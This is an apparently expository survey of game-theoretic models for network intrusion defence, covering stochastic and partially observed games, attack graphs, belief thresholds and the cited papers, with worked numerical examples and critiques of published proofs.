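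A solver for these games can also answer questions that aren't about reaching a target. For example, a company may want to know whether it will always eventually get intruders out of its network, however often they get in. Such questions can be modelled as parity games, in which the winner depends on which kinds of state recur for ever. Berthon, Katoen and Zhou show in *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games* how to turn stochastic parity games into reachability games in polynomial time.

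### What changes when a player can't see

Partial observation makes the comparable question far harder. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*, considered a single planner who can't fully see the state and has no opponent or time limit. They proved that it is undecidable whether some plan reaches the goal with a probability above a given threshold, meaning that no algorithm answers correctly in every case, however long it runs.

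A defender who receives no signals and only issues commands, such as reinstall, wait, reinstall, illustrates the difficulty. It is easy to calculate how well any one sequence of commands works, but there are infinitely many sequences, a longer one might always do slightly better, and there is no general rule for when to stop looking. With full observation, there are only finitely many tables to compare.

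A deadline makes the question decidable because it leaves finitely many plans, though the number can still be enormous. If the defender has three actions per turn and gets either an alert or silence between turns, a ten-turn plan must specify an action for each of 1,023 possible records, so there are 3¹⁰²³ plans.

The undecidability result is a good reason to start with full observation, but it concerns only the worst case. Many particular games with hidden moves can be solved, at least approximately, so the theorem doesn't show that a given company's game can't be.

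The good news about full observation also needs a qualification, since "polynomial" here means polynomial in the number of states, which can double with every capability in the attack graph. Durkota, Lisý, Bošanský and colleagues (2015) faced this problem in *Optimal Network Security Hardening Using Attack Graph Games*. Their defender adds honeypots, fake machines meant to attract attackers, to a network, and the attacker then chooses the best plan that the attack graph allows. Even when the honeypots are fixed and only the attacker has a decision to make, finding the best plan is NP-hard, which means that no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. Durkota and colleagues find the plan by translating the graph into a one-player game and ruling out many plans without examining them in full.

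### The virus example, phase by phase

Small games avoid these problems, and the virus example from Aslanyan and colleagues can be solved by hand. Its tree splits into three phases, which are the largest parts with no order of events inside them. In the first, the attacker delivers the virus by e-mail, USB stick or both. In the second, an anti-virus scan misses the virus with probability 0.3. In the third, the virus executes, and the defender can counter it by restoring the registry, a step that fails with probability 0.15. The attacker has to get through all three in order. In other trees, a later phase may be a fallback that makes sense only if an earlier one has failed.

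The defender moves first in any phase where both players have actions. Only the attacker acts during delivery, only the defender acts during the scan, and both act during execution.

The value comes from backward induction, which means solving the last phase first and working back to the start.

| Phase | Choice | Attack succeeds from here with probability |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | defender restores the registry | 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.1125 |
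| | defender does nothing | 0.75 |
| Scan | defender runs the anti-virus | 0.3 × 0.1125 = 0.03375 |
| | defender does nothing | 0.1125 |
| Delivery | attacker uses e-mail only | 0.2 × 0.03375 = 0.00675 |
| | attacker uses USB only | 0.6 × 0.03375 = 0.02025 |
| | attacker uses both | 0.68 × 0.03375 = 0.02295 |

The value of the game is therefore about 0.023. A manager who used the e-mail-only attacker's figure of 0.00675 for any attacker would underestimate the risk by a factor of 3.4.

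Aslanyan and colleagues write each strategy as a decision tree that branches on what has happened so far. Either player's tree can branch on whether an earlier phase succeeded, but only the attacker's can also branch on what the other player is doing in the current phase. For example, before trying to execute the virus, the attacker can check whether the defender is restoring the registry.

The defender can achieve 0.023 without seeing anything. A defender who runs the anti-virus and restores the registry every time, without checking whether either is necessary, gets the same result, because the calculation includes no penalty for using either defence.

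Seeing the state becomes valuable once defences cost something. A defender who sees how each phase ends restores the registry only if the virus has arrived and survived the scan, which happens in 0.68 × 0.3 = 20.4% of attacks. Suppose restoring it is disruptive, and the company will accept it in no more than 20.4% of attacks. A defender who can't see has to spread those restorations at random, and will usually waste them on attacks that have already failed. The attack then succeeds with probability

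0.68 × 0.3 × 0.75 × (0.204 × 0.15 + 0.796) ≈ 0.126.

With the same number of restorations, a defender who can't see does more than five times worse than one who can. An analysis based only on success probabilities can make assuming full observation look harmless when it isn't.

Costs also matter to the attacker, and they can undo one advantage of full observation. If the e-mail costs the attacker 10 and the USB stick 100, and the attacker can spend 60 on average, always using the e-mail stays within the budget and succeeds with probability 0.00675. Tossing a coin between the e-mail alone and both methods also costs 60 on average, but succeeds with probability 0.01485. So a player with two aims to balance may have to choose at random to do best.

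Aslanyan and colleagues' method can handle such trade-offs by computing a Pareto curve, which shows the highest success probability available at each cost. They applied the method to a warehouse that tracks its goods with RFID (radio-frequency identification) tags, a system that other researchers had already studied with attack-defence trees.

### Whose view is it safe to assume?

Full observation gives both players extra information, which affects the calculated risk in opposite directions. In a zero-sum game, seeing more never lowers the attacker's best result, because the attacker can always ignore the extra information. Assuming that the attacker sees everything can therefore only make the calculated risk too high. By the same argument, assuming that the defender sees everything can only make it too low.

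A variation on the virus example shows how much this can matter. The attacker now has time to use only one delivery method, and the defender to block only one. Blocking always works, and there are no later phases.

| What the players see | Virus gets in with probability |
|---|---|
| The attacker sees what the defender has blocked | 0.20 |
| Neither sees the other's choice | 0.15 |
| The defender sees which method the attacker is using | 0 |

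If the attacker can see the defender's choice, the defender should block the USB stick, and the attacker's e-mail then succeeds with probability 0.2. If neither can see the other's choice, the defender should block the stick three times out of four and the e-mail otherwise, so that either method succeeds with probability 0.15. If the defender can see the attacker's choice, the defender blocks that method and the virus never gets in.

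Suppose that neither side sees the other's choice. An analyst who wrongly assumes that the attacker sees the defender's choice will overstate the risk by a third, and the company may spend more on defence than it needs to. If the analyst instead assumes that the defender sees the attacker's choice, they will conclude that there is no risk.

The games from Aslanyan and colleagues combine a cautious assumption, that the attacker sees what the defender is doing within a phase, with an incautious one, that the defender learns between phases whether the last phase succeeded. The two errors needn't cancel, so without further argument the value of such a game can't be treated as an upper or a lower bound on the real risk. The same weakness affects the small game from the previous section, in which the defender removes an intruder with probability 0.85 and the attacker's final step works with probability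 0.74. Its value of 0.116 depends on the assumption that the defender notices the intruder before the final step.

Assuming that the attacker sees everything is a mistake in two situations, even if the assumption is cautious. One is when the defender uses deception. A honeypot works only if the attacker can't tell that it's fake. In a model with full observation the attacker always can, so honeypots look worthless. An analyst who wants to know how many to buy therefore needs a model that hides something from the attacker.

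The other is deterrence. Suppose a theft is worth 10 to an attacker and an attempt costs 3. Attempts succeed with probability 0.1 at well-defended companies and 0.7 at the rest. An attacker who can see that a company is well defended will leave it alone, since an attempt would bring in only 1 on average. If the attacker can't tell the companies apart and half of them are well defended, an attempt brings in 4 on average. The attacker therefore goes ahead, and a well-defended company loses its data one time in ten. It would have faced no risk if the attacker could have seen its defenses. The argument for caution fails here because the game is no longer zero-sum, as the attacker saves money by staying away without making the company worse off.

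### A benchmark for a defender who sees less

Full-observation models assume that the defender sees more than it really does. The value of the full-observation game is therefore an upper limit on how well a real defender can do against an attacker who sees everything, because a defender with a partial view can't do better against that attacker than one with a complete view.

The analyst can often find a worst case too, by picking any plan that the defender could follow with the information it really has, such as restoring the registry every time, and calculating the attacker's best response. Only one player has choices left, so this is the same kind of calculation as the auditor's check. The value for a defender with a partial view lies between the two results. In the virus example with free defences, both results are 0.023, so a more complicated model is unnecessary.

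The gap can also be wide. Suppose an intruder has broken into one of two machines, with equal probability, and the defender has time to clean only one before the intruder steals the data. Cleaning works with probability 0.85. If the defender knows which machine to clean, the theft succeeds with probability 0.15. If it always cleans the first machine, the theft succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 = 0.575. If it follows an alarm that points to the right machine four times out of five, the probability is 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.32.

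These figures can guide spending. Even a perfect alarm could not get the risk below 0.15, so if the company can't accept more than 0.10, it needs a more reliable way of cleaning machines, or fewer intrusions to begin with. If it can accept 0.20, the benchmark can't show whether its defences are enough, because that depends on how good the alarm is. Failing the benchmark is therefore more informative than passing it. This may not hold if the attacker sees much less than the model assumes, because the defender might then do better than the benchmark.

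*Adaptive MTD Security using Markov Game Modeling* (Chowdhary, Sengupta, Alshamrani and colleagues, 2019) uses a game of this family to decide where a defender should look. It models an attack on a cloud network as a zero-sum Markov game (another name for a stochastic game) played on an attack graph. The rewards and probabilities come from CVSS scores, so they have the problems of treating severity as likelihood. The paper finds the attacker's best policy and places countermeasures so that the defender always detects it, which forces the attacker to use a more expensive one. The defender makes this decision before any attack begins, so it can use the answer without having seen an intruder.

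## Hiding moves inside a game that both sides can see

When a defender misses some of an intruder's moves, an analyst can sometimes still use the methods for fully observed games by rewriting the problem as a game in which nothing is hidden. The new game can either fold each hidden move into the next visible one or postpone the hidden moves until the defender has acted. This is useful because PRISM-games requires full observation for games of this kind, and Khakpour and Parker knew of no practical tool for stochastic games with partial observation when they wrote their 2022 preprint. Both approaches assume one-sided partial observation, which means that the attacker sees every move and only the defender's view is limited.

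### Merging the steps that the defender misses

Khakpour and Parker divide the attack steps into observable ones, which show the defender the new capability when they succeed, and unobservable ones, whose success only the attacker knows about. The game therefore keeps two copies of each variable that the defender might react to, one for what the attacker holds and one for what the defender has seen.

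In the four-step example, the attacker wants to take down the server plycent03 and can reach it directly or through plycent02, where tampering with memory gives root access. Suppose the company's monitoring can't detect memory tampering. The defender then never learns whether the attacker has root access on plycent02, but it knows what the attacker would need for the indirect-access step: an open route to plycent02, the flaw on that machine, and a connection from there to plycent03. These are the step's "observable prerequisites". If all three exist, the attacker could reach plycent03 at any moment.

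The algorithm finds such prerequisites by working backwards from an observable step and looking at each thing the step requires:

- If the requirement is a fact from the network scan, the algorithm keeps it.
- If an observable step produces it, the algorithm also keeps it, because the defender would have seen the attacker gain it.
- If an unobservable step produces it, the algorithm replaces it with whatever that step requires, and examines those requirements in the same way.

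The algorithm also remembers which steps it has already visited, so that it doesn't go round in circles.

If the attacker can gain a capability in several ways, a step that requires it has several sets of prerequisites. Suppose the defender can see direct access to plycent03 but not indirect access. The denial-of-service step then has one set for the direct route, which includes access to the service on plycent03, and another for the indirect route, which replaces this access with root access on plycent02 and a connection to plycent03. Whether the defender knows about the capability therefore depends on how the attacker gained it.

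Each set becomes a single attack step in the new game, available when everything in the set is true. The merged step's probability of success is the product of the probabilities along the path. If the defender can see only the final denial-of-service step, the whole graph reduces to two merged steps, one for each route. In the 2024 paper, the direct route has a 0.8 chance of gaining access and a 0.74 chance of bringing the server down, so the merged step succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.74 = 0.59. The preprint uses 0.92 for the first step and gets 0.68. As in the fully observed game, the analyst can't use MulVAL's cumulative scores because they would count the earlier steps twice.

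Merging also makes the games smaller. Khakpour and Parker ran six experiments, each with full observation and then with one to four of the attacker's actions hidden. They hid the actions hardest to tell apart from normal activity. In the fifth experiment, the total number of states and transitions fell from about 9.7 million with full observation to 6.2, 2.9, 1.5 and 0.6 million with one, two, three and four actions hidden. They suggest using the method to shrink large games even when the defender can see everything, by merging steps that would not trigger any defence.

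Partial observation usually makes a game much harder to solve, because the solution has to cover what the defender should do while it is unsure whether a hidden step has succeeded. The merged game leaves out that question, so it is easier to solve even though the defender sees less.

### What the theorems promise

Khakpour and Parker state two theorems, that a defence objective holds in the original game exactly when it holds in the merged one, and that PRISM-games finds the same winning strategies for the defender in both. If so, a security team could solve the merged game and follow the resulting plan on the real network without needing any fact the team can't see.

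The most important condition of the theorems is that every capability that can trigger a defence must be observable. The objective may also mention only observable things, so an analyst can ask whether plycent03 will ever go down, but not whether the attacker will ever have hidden root access on plycent02. The objective must be something the defender guarantees, not the attacker. It also can't include a deadline, because merging changes the number of steps. This rules out some useful questions, such as whether the defender can hold out for ten more steps while a backup finishes.

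### An attacker who tries again

The proof in the preprint's appendix seems to need a further condition. Its first part shows that whenever a visible move is possible in one game, a matching move is possible in the other. Moves match as long as both have a probability above zero, so a move that works 59 times in 100 could match one that works once in 100. A separate lemma has to show that the probabilities are equal. It multiplies the probabilities along a hidden path, on the grounds that "the attacker gains a new capability in each attempt" and so can never loop. But in the game as Khakpour and Parker define it, any attempt can fail, which leaves everything as it was and lets the attacker try again.

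If the second step fails, an attacker who takes the steps one at a time keeps the first success, but an attacker in the merged game has to repeat the whole path.

To see how large the difference can be, consider an attack with a hidden step that works with probability 0.8, followed by a visible one that works with probability 0.74. Whenever the defender gets a turn, it tries to patch the flaw that the visible step uses. The patch works with probability 0.85 and ends the attack. The attack then succeeds with these probabilities:

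| When the defender gets a turn | Separate steps | Merged step |
|---|---|---|
| Never, but the attacker has only one try at each step | 0.592 | 0.592 |
| After each failed try at the visible step | 0.770 | 0.631 |
| After every try, hidden or visible | 0.095 | 0.631 |

In the second row, an attacker who takes separate steps can repeat the hidden one undisturbed until it works. Once it works, the probability of success is w = 0.74 + 0.26 × 0.15w, which gives 0.770. The merged attacker fails more often, and every failure gives the defender a turn, even when the real attacker would have failed without doing anything visible. The merged attacker's probability of success is m = 0.592 + 0.408 × 0.15m, which gives 0.631, so the merged game understates the risk.

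Merging the two steps greatly overstates the risk in the third row, because the real attacker has to survive a patching attempt between them, while the merged attacker takes both in one turn. The defender patches at every opportunity, so it needs no information about the hidden step.

The theorems therefore can't hold for every scheduler. The merged game is right if a failure anywhere on a hidden path makes the attacker lose all progress along it, and if the defender never gets a turn partway through. The schedulers in the case study, which return control to the defender after certain types of action, can easily produce a case like the second row. If the attacker can repeat the hidden steps undisturbed, the analyst can correct the merged game by treating those steps as certain to succeed and giving the merged step a probability of 0.74, which restores the correct answer of 0.770.

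One could defend the product by interpreting the probabilities differently. In *An Attack Graph-Based Probabilistic Security Metric*, the source of the scores that MulVAL computes, Wang, Islam and colleagues define a step's score as the fraction of attackers who can and will carry it out, so repeating a step "should not affect the metric". On this reading, an attacker who fails once will always fail, and the product is correct if the two abilities are independent, with 0.592 being the fraction of attackers able to complete both steps. But the rest of the game is then wrong, with or without merging, because it gives an attacker who failed another chance on the next turn. The analyst has to choose one interpretation and use it throughout.

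### Defending against something that nobody has seen

Khakpour and Parker say the condition that every trigger must be observable is restrictive in theory but realistic and necessary, since "it's impossible to react to an invisible action". If a game includes a defence against a hidden capability, they suggest moving the defence to an earlier step that the defender can see, or deleting it. They write that the results "won't be wrong, but they might be less optimal".

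Although a defender cannot react to an invisible action, it can still undo one through routine measures. A company that reinstalls its laptops every month will remove intruders it never knew about. Khakpour and Parker list regular vulnerability scans and early patching as proactive defences. Their model handles these when they change something the defender can see, such as whether a known flaw exists. It cannot represent a routine reinstallation that removes hidden root access, because a capability that a defence can revoke has to be among the defender's variables, and the theorems then require it to be observable.

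In the running example, where the defender tries to remove the intruder at every turn, the attack succeeds with probability 0.116. Now suppose the defender can't see the intruder arrive but does notice a failed attempt at the final step.

If the defender runs the removal procedure at every turn, the attack still succeeds with probability 0.116. If the analyst deletes the hidden trigger, as Khakpour and Parker suggest, the defender does nothing until the first failed attempt, and the probability is 0.770. Moving the defence to an earlier visible event, such as a suspicious login, could return the probability to 0.116. But the defender would then have to respond to every suspicious login, and some intruders get in without one.

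Khakpour and Parker are right that deleting a defence from the model errs on the safe side, because removing an option from the defender can't lower the calculated risk. But the omission could still mislead a company deciding what to buy. Without routine checks in the model, a better detection system appears to reduce the risk from 0.770 to 0.116, but monthly reinstallation might already have achieved most of that reduction.

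Routine checks are costly because most of them are done on clean machines. Suppose a check costs 1 and a theft costs 1,000. Checking a machine that has an intruder lowers the probability of theft by 0.654, which saves 654 on average. If one machine in 100 has an intruder, the average check saves about 6.5, well above its cost, but if only one in 1,000 does, the saving falls to about 0.65 and the check isn't worth doing. An alarm that is usually false can still justify a check if it raises the odds of an intruder enough.

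The merged game can't represent this decision because it doesn't record how likely the defender thinks a hidden intrusion is. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025), a thesis on automated intrusion response, instead uses a one-sided partially observed game in which the defender's belief is part of the model.

In two other security games, the defender mainly takes precautions and doesn't wait to see an intruder. In *Intrusion Detection Policies*, an example model for PRISM-games, the defender chooses a set of detection rules in each round while the attacker chooses an attack. Each set catches only some attacks, and the defender tries to minimise the damage from those it misses. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026), the defender decides which points of an attack graph to protect before the attacker advances.

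### Letting the hidden player move later

*Security-Aware Synthesis Using Delayed-Action Games* (Elfar, Wang and Pajic, 2019) keeps the hidden moves in the game but changes when they happen. Its example is a drone that flies over a grid and navigates by GPS. An attacker sends it false signals to push it off course, but has to keep the error small to avoid detection. If the drone is steering north, the attacker can make it go north, north-east or north-west, and in each case the drone registers a move north.

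A human operator can try to find the drone's true position by examining its camera images. The chance of success depends on both the drone's actual position and its estimated position, partly because some places have more recognisable landmarks than others.

If the drone flies north twice and the operator then checks its position, the events happen in this order:

1. The drone flies north, and the attacker picks the first diversion.
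2. The drone flies north again, and the attacker picks the second diversion.
3. The operator checks the position.

In a fully observed game with this order, the drone would see the first diversion and correct for it. The delayed-action game changes the order:

1. The drone flies north twice, and the operator requests a check.
2. The attacker picks the first diversion and then the second.
3. Chance decides whether the check works.

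When the drone chooses its second move, it now knows everything that has happened in the game so far. It doesn't know about the diversions because the attacker hasn't chosen them yet. PRISM-games can therefore solve the game without special treatment of hidden information.

After two moves north, the attacker could have diverted the drone to any of five cells: its estimated position, or one of the two nearest cells on either side. If the check works, the drone gets its true position, and a new round starts from there. If the check fails, the game erases the diversions but keeps the list of the drone's own moves. When the operator next requests a check, the attacker chooses every diversion again from the beginning of the list. The game has to erase the diversions because a drone with full observation could otherwise read its true position from the game's state after a failed check.

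### When the reordering works

The method requires that, until the next check, the hidden moves have no effect that the observer could notice or that would interfere with its actions. GPS spoofing fits this requirement well because the drone carries out its planned moves wherever it really is, and the diversions add up. Many network attacks don't meet it. Khakpour and Parker give the example of ransomware that takes over a machine and locks the defender out. If this happens on Monday, a command the defender sends on Tuesday will fail, but a game that postpones the attack until after the command would let the command succeed.

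Elfar and colleagues also define the game so that only the checks have random outcomes. The drone's moves and the attacker's diversions always work. Almost every step in an attack graph can fail, so an analyst would have to extend the definition before using it for something like the running example.

The number of moves the drone can make between successful checks must also be limited, or the list of moves could grow forever. The analyst also has to account for hazards along the way, because a drone might pass through one and be somewhere safe by the time of the check. Elfar and colleagues therefore work out, after each move, where the drone could be if the attacker played all the postponed moves at that point.

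They prove that for every sequence of play in the original game that begins and ends with both sides knowing the drone's position, the delayed game contains a sequence with the same moves in a different order. Both sequences lead to the same position with the same probability.

This result concerns which sequences of play can happen, not which strategies are best. The two games can have different values because the new order gives the attacker two advantages.

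The first is foresight. Suppose the drone flies north and then tosses a coin to decide between north-east and north-west. There are hazards two columns to the east and two columns to the west of its starting point, and the attacker can interfere only with the first move. To make the drone hit a hazard, the attacker has to push it towards the side it will later choose. A real attacker has to guess and succeeds half the time, but the attacker in the delayed game already knows the result of the toss and always succeeds. So the drone gains nothing from being unpredictable, which is one of the main defences against an opponent who has to commit first.

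The second advantage comes from erasing the diversions after a failed check. Suppose the attacker pushes the drone either west or east at the start, and the operator later makes two checks. The first works with probability 0.3 if the drone is on the western path and 0.9 if it is on the eastern one. The second check covers different ground, and its probabilities are reversed. A real attacker has to pick one path, and both checks fail with probability 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. In the delayed game, the attacker can choose west for the first check and then, once it has failed, choose east for the second. Both checks then fail with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, which is seven times as high.

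Both advantages make the calculated risk too high. The attacker in the delayed game can always ignore them and play as a real attacker would, while the drone's plan uses only information that a real drone has. If the plan limits the risk to 0.2 in the delayed game, it should keep it at or below 0.2 in reality, provided that the analyst has checked for hazards along the way. The delayed game is therefore a safer basis for a guarantee than the merged game, which can overstate or understate the risk.

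However, the analysis may reject defences that would work. Elfar and colleagues acknowledge that their method produces conservative strategies because it assumes an attacker who knows the drone's moves in advance, and that in some systems this can easily leave no feasible strategy.

### What happened to the drone

Elfar and colleagues tried the method on an eight-by-eight map with a base, a target and several hazards. They assigned each check a probability of success based on the features of the drone's true and believed locations. The attacker couldn't interfere with at least the first move.

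In the opening round, the best time for a check depended on when attacks could start. If they could start after the second move, a check was most likely to work after the fourth, and the drone could still avoid the hazards for up to six moves. If they could start after the first move, the best time was after the third, and by the sixth move no flight plan was safe.

The operator needed to make at least three checks over the whole flight. With fewer, the attacker could reduce the drone's probability of reaching the target to zero. With three, the probability was between 33.7% and 94.4%, depending on what the attacker did, so only 33.7% was guaranteed. The range is wide because the method does not account for how likely each kind of attacker is.

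Planning further ahead between checks took much more computation. With attacks possible after the first move, a round of up to four moves had 11,608 states, and PRISM-games built the model in about three seconds. A round of up to seven moves had 876,550 states and took nearly four minutes. The whole problem stayed manageable because each successful check starts a new round from a known position, so Elfar and colleagues could solve the rounds separately and combine them into a model of the full flight with only 6,212 states.

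All of this depends on checks that reveal the truth when they work. An attacker who could also tamper with the camera picture might make a check confirm the wrong position. *Reactive Synthesis of Sensor Revealing Strategies in Hypergames on Graphs* (2024) studies a game in which the defender chooses which sensors to consult, and the attacker sees this choice before deciding which sensors to attack. The paper keeps track of which states would look the same to the defender, given the sensors consulted and those under attack, rather than reordering the moves.

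## Modelling what the defender cannot see

Rewriting hidden moves as visible ones works only under strict conditions. Other researchers keep the moves hidden and let the defender act on evidence that may mislead, such as alerts and log entries. In their view, the main and hardest part of a defender's job is working out whether anyone has broken in, and a model that assumes the defender already knows leaves this out. However, games with hidden states are much harder to solve, and if the game has no time limit, some questions about it have no general algorithm.

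### An early model and its critics

*Game Strategies in Network Security* (Lye and Wing, 2002) models a small campus network as a game, and later authors often cite it as assuming perfect information. The network has a public web server, a private file server and a private workstation. The attacker can deface the website, flood the network with traffic from inside, or steal data. Fully describing the machines and the traffic between them would take about four billion states. Lye and Wing picked 18 of these by hand. In each state, the attacker and the administrator choose simultaneously from three actions.

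Lye and Wing wrote the game as a nonlinear program, a kind of optimisation problem. A 600 MHz computer took about 45 minutes to find a Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing only their own. The game may have other equilibria.

Lye and Wing measure payoffs in minutes of recovery work. The administrator's expected loss is 207 minutes starting from normal operation and 1,049 once the attacker controls the file server. Most of the second figure comes from a value of 999 that they assigned to data theft to reflect its seriousness, so it isn't a forecast of actual recovery time. They chose the transition probabilities by intuition.

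In *A Stochastic Game Model with Imperfect Information in Cyber Security*, Bedi, Shiva and colleagues object that Lye and Wing's model gives both players perfect information about the current state, which implies that the defender always detects an attack. But Lye and Wing assume that the administrator doesn't know whether there is an attacker, and they say that some of the attacker's actions go unseen. When a compromised account is hidden, they give the administrator an empty set of actions. For example, once the attacker has installed a password-stealing program on the web server, the administrator's strategy is to choose each of three actions about a third of the time. All three seem to be copies of "do nothing", which Lye and Wing added to give every state the same number of actions.

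The objection applies better to the rest of the solution. If the attacker has broken in through the web software, the administrator should remove the compromised account with probability 0.67, install a detector with probability 0.19 and otherwise do nothing. If the attacker came in through the file-transfer software, the administrator should take one particular action with probability 0.96. An administrator who can't tell these two break-ins apart can't follow the plan. In this model the administrator either recognises a state exactly or can do nothing in it, so the model can't represent a suspicion. Using an empty set of actions also treats not knowing about an intruder as being unable to act, although a real administrator can install a detector as a precaution.

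Bedi, Shiva and colleagues instead propose a model in which the defender has a sensor that sometimes misreports the state, and knows how often it does so. The game is zero-sum, and the defender computes its strategy before play begins. They show that if this defender follows the perfect-information strategy, the players are no longer in equilibrium and the attacker can do better. Their remedy requires the defender to know the sensor's error rate, which is difficult when intruders are trying to raise it.

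### From an alert to a probability

A defender who does know the error rate can calculate the probability that an alert means there is an intruder. In the running example, an attacker has just gained access to a machine. Suppose this happens on one day in 100, and the monitoring system raises an alert on 80% of those days and on 5% of the others. Over 10,000 days, there will be on average 80 alerts from the 100 days with an intruder and 495 false alerts from the 9,900 days without one. The probability that there is an intruder when the defender sees an alert is therefore 80/575, or about 0.14.

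This probability is the defender's belief. In general, if b is the belief just before some observation o, the belief afterwards is

b′ = b · z(o | intruder) / [b · z(o | intruder) + (1 − b) · z(o | no intruder)],

where z(o | intruder) is the probability of seeing o when there is an intruder. This is Bayes' rule. Silence is evidence too, and a day without an alert lowers the belief from 0.01 to 0.002. If a second, independent monitoring system with the same error rates also raises an alert, the belief goes up from 0.14 to 0.72.

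The belief replaces the whole record of past alerts. Two defenders with different histories but the same belief face the same decision problem, so they can use the same plan. The plan must now assign an action to each of infinitely many possible beliefs, so it can no longer be a table with one row per state.

### Why the plan is often a threshold

Suppose that responding means taking the machine offline, at a cost of 50, and that a theft costs 1,000. As before, the theft succeeds with probability 0.116 if the defender responds as soon as the intruder arrives, and 0.770 if it waits for a failed attempt at the final step. Ignoring the cost of any later responses, the expected cost is about 50 + 116b for responding now and 770b for waiting. The two are equal at b = 0.076, so the defender should respond whenever its belief is higher than that, as it is after a single alert.

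| When the defender responds | Probability that an intruder succeeds | Expected cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Only after a failed attempt | 0.770 | 7.7 |
| Every day | 0.116 | 51.2 |
| After an alert | 0.246 | 5.3 |
| Exactly when an intruder arrives | 0.116 | 1.7 |

Only a defender with full observation can achieve the results in the last row. An analyst who assumed full observation here would estimate the expected cost at about a third, and the probability of a successful theft at less than half, of their values under the best realistic plan.

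Thresholds also occur in much more complicated problems. The expected cost of any plan for the defender, however elaborate, is (1 − b) times its cost when there is no intruder plus b times its cost when there is one, so a graph of expected cost against b is a straight line. Responding at once is one such plan. If its line is the lowest at both b = 0.3 and b = 1, every other line lies on or above it at those two points, and therefore everywhere between them. So if the defender should respond when it is certain of an intruder, the beliefs at which it should respond form an unbroken range from the threshold up to certainty.

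Some of the competing lines represent plans such as "wait for one more alert". Adding them can only make waiting more attractive, so the threshold may rise above the 0.076 from the simple comparison.

The argument relies on the defender having only one unknown. If an intruder could be on any of several machines, the belief is a list of probabilities, and the threshold becomes a boundary that can be hard to describe. The argument also relies on a response ending the incident and on the attacker not adapting.

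An attacker who does adapt can change what an alert means. Suppose the intruder works slowly and sets off an alert only 10% of the time. The defender's belief after an alert is now only 0.02, which is below the threshold, so a defender who knows this should ignore alerts. But then the intruder has no reason to work slowly and speeds up, which makes alerts informative, and the defender should respond to them again. If working slowly has any disadvantage for the attacker, this cycle can continue indefinitely unless the players randomise, so unpredictability can be valuable.

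To calculate its belief, the defender therefore needs a theory of what the attacker is doing as well as data about the sensor. In a game model, that theory is the assumption that the attacker plays its best strategy.

### An attacker who can read the alerts

Most games that researchers solve directly have one-sided partial observation, meaning that the attacker still sees everything. *CSLE* (Hammar, 2026) describes one that Hammar and Rolf Stadler analysed earlier. The attacker decides when to begin and end an intrusion. The defender has a fixed number of responses, such as blocking network traffic, and decides when to use each one. These timing decisions are called optimal stopping problems. Both players choose simultaneously in each time step. The defender gains for responding during an intrusion, and loses for each step in which it leaves an intrusion unanswered and for responding when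 there is none.

The defender's evidence is the number of alerts in each 30-second interval, weighted by severity. Hammar measured these counts on a "digital twin", a virtual copy of a network that runs the same software. The data cover 23,000 intervals, or about eight days. The weighted count is usually below 5,000 with or without an intrusion, and only much higher counts clearly indicate one. A defender therefore learns little from most single readings and has to combine many of them.

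The attacker sees the true state, the defender's past actions and every alert the defender receives. *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes the same assumption in a related game and gives three reasons: it is true of insiders, defenders generally don't know what information an attacker has, and it makes the game easier to compute.

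The last reason is probably the most important. If the attacker sees all of the defender's evidence, it can work out the defender's belief, which can then be part of the game's state. If the attacker couldn't see the alerts, it would need a belief about the defender's belief, the defender would need a belief about that, and so on without end.

Insiders are a weak reason to assume that the attacker knows the defender's belief, since they are a narrow case and even an employee who steals data may have no access to the alert console. Uncertainty about what the attacker sees is a better reason, because the assumption errs on the side of caution, but it may greatly overstate what the attacker can do. An attacker who knows that the defender's belief is 0.07 and its threshold is 0.076 can pause until the belief falls, and few intruders could time their actions so precisely.

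Hammar's game is also zero-sum, so the modelled attacker benefits from tricking the defender into blocking its own customers, even if a real thief wouldn't care.

### Learning a defence in a replica

To find strategies for this game, Hammar uses fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly learns a good reply to the average of the opponent's past strategies. The players learn in a simulation, because an action that takes minutes in the digital twin takes milliseconds there. Hammar then tested the resulting defence in the twin, where it usually did slightly worse than in the simulation, as one would expect when a model leaves out things like network delays.

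A solver for a fully observed game can return a value with upper and lower bounds. Fictitious play with learned replies returns a strategy and an estimate of its "exploitability", which measures how far the players are from equilibrium and is zero when they reach it. But estimating exploitability requires finding the best reply to a strategy, and if the learning algorithm misses that reply, the strategy will look safer than it is.

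Hammar reports that the learned strategies clearly beat simpler ones, including one that blocks traffic whenever the defender's belief exceeds 0.75. That strategy may have lost because 0.75 is the wrong threshold, so the result doesn't show that thresholds work badly. In the running example, 0.75 would be right only if a response cost about 490 instead of 50. A better test would compare the learned strategy with the best possible threshold.

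CSLE does come with a theorem about errors in the model. If the model's probabilities for the next state are off by at most α in total, then the calculated value of any pair of strategies is off by at most

αγβ / (1 − γ)²,

where β is the largest reward or loss in one step and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Hammar uses γ = 0.99. With an error of only α = 0.01, the bound is 99β. Since the total discounted reward always lies between −100β and 100β, the theorem guarantees very little in practice.

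However, one experiment suggests that an inaccurate model may still lead to good responses, even when the risk it calculates is wrong. In the digital twin, an intrusion begins with probability 0.01 per time step. Hammar gave the simulation other values for this probability and trained a defence on each. The performance predicted in simulation changed noticeably, but the defences' actual performance in the twin changed only a little. Many values of the probability can lead to nearly the same plan, just as a defender with a threshold of 0.076 responds to an alert whether its belief is 0.10 or 0.30.

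Hammar has not tried the strategies on a production network, for safety and operational reasons.

### When the defender's model is wrong

If a defender gives the true explanation of an attack a probability of zero, updating by Bayes' rule will never raise it, whatever the evidence. When the NotPetya malware spread around the world in 2017, researchers first took it for a version of the Petya ransomware, and many organisations responded as they would to ransomware. Its makers had actually designed it to destroy data. A defender who had given destructive malware a probability of zero could not have learned this through Bayesian updating.

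Hammar and colleagues use this case to motivate a method for defenders whose models may all be wrong. The defender starts with a conjecture, a probability distribution over possible models of the network and the attacker, and updates it with Bayes' rule as evidence arrives. It chooses actions by "rollout", which means simulating each option a few steps ahead and assuming that a simpler strategy takes over after that. The attacker does the same with its own conjecture.

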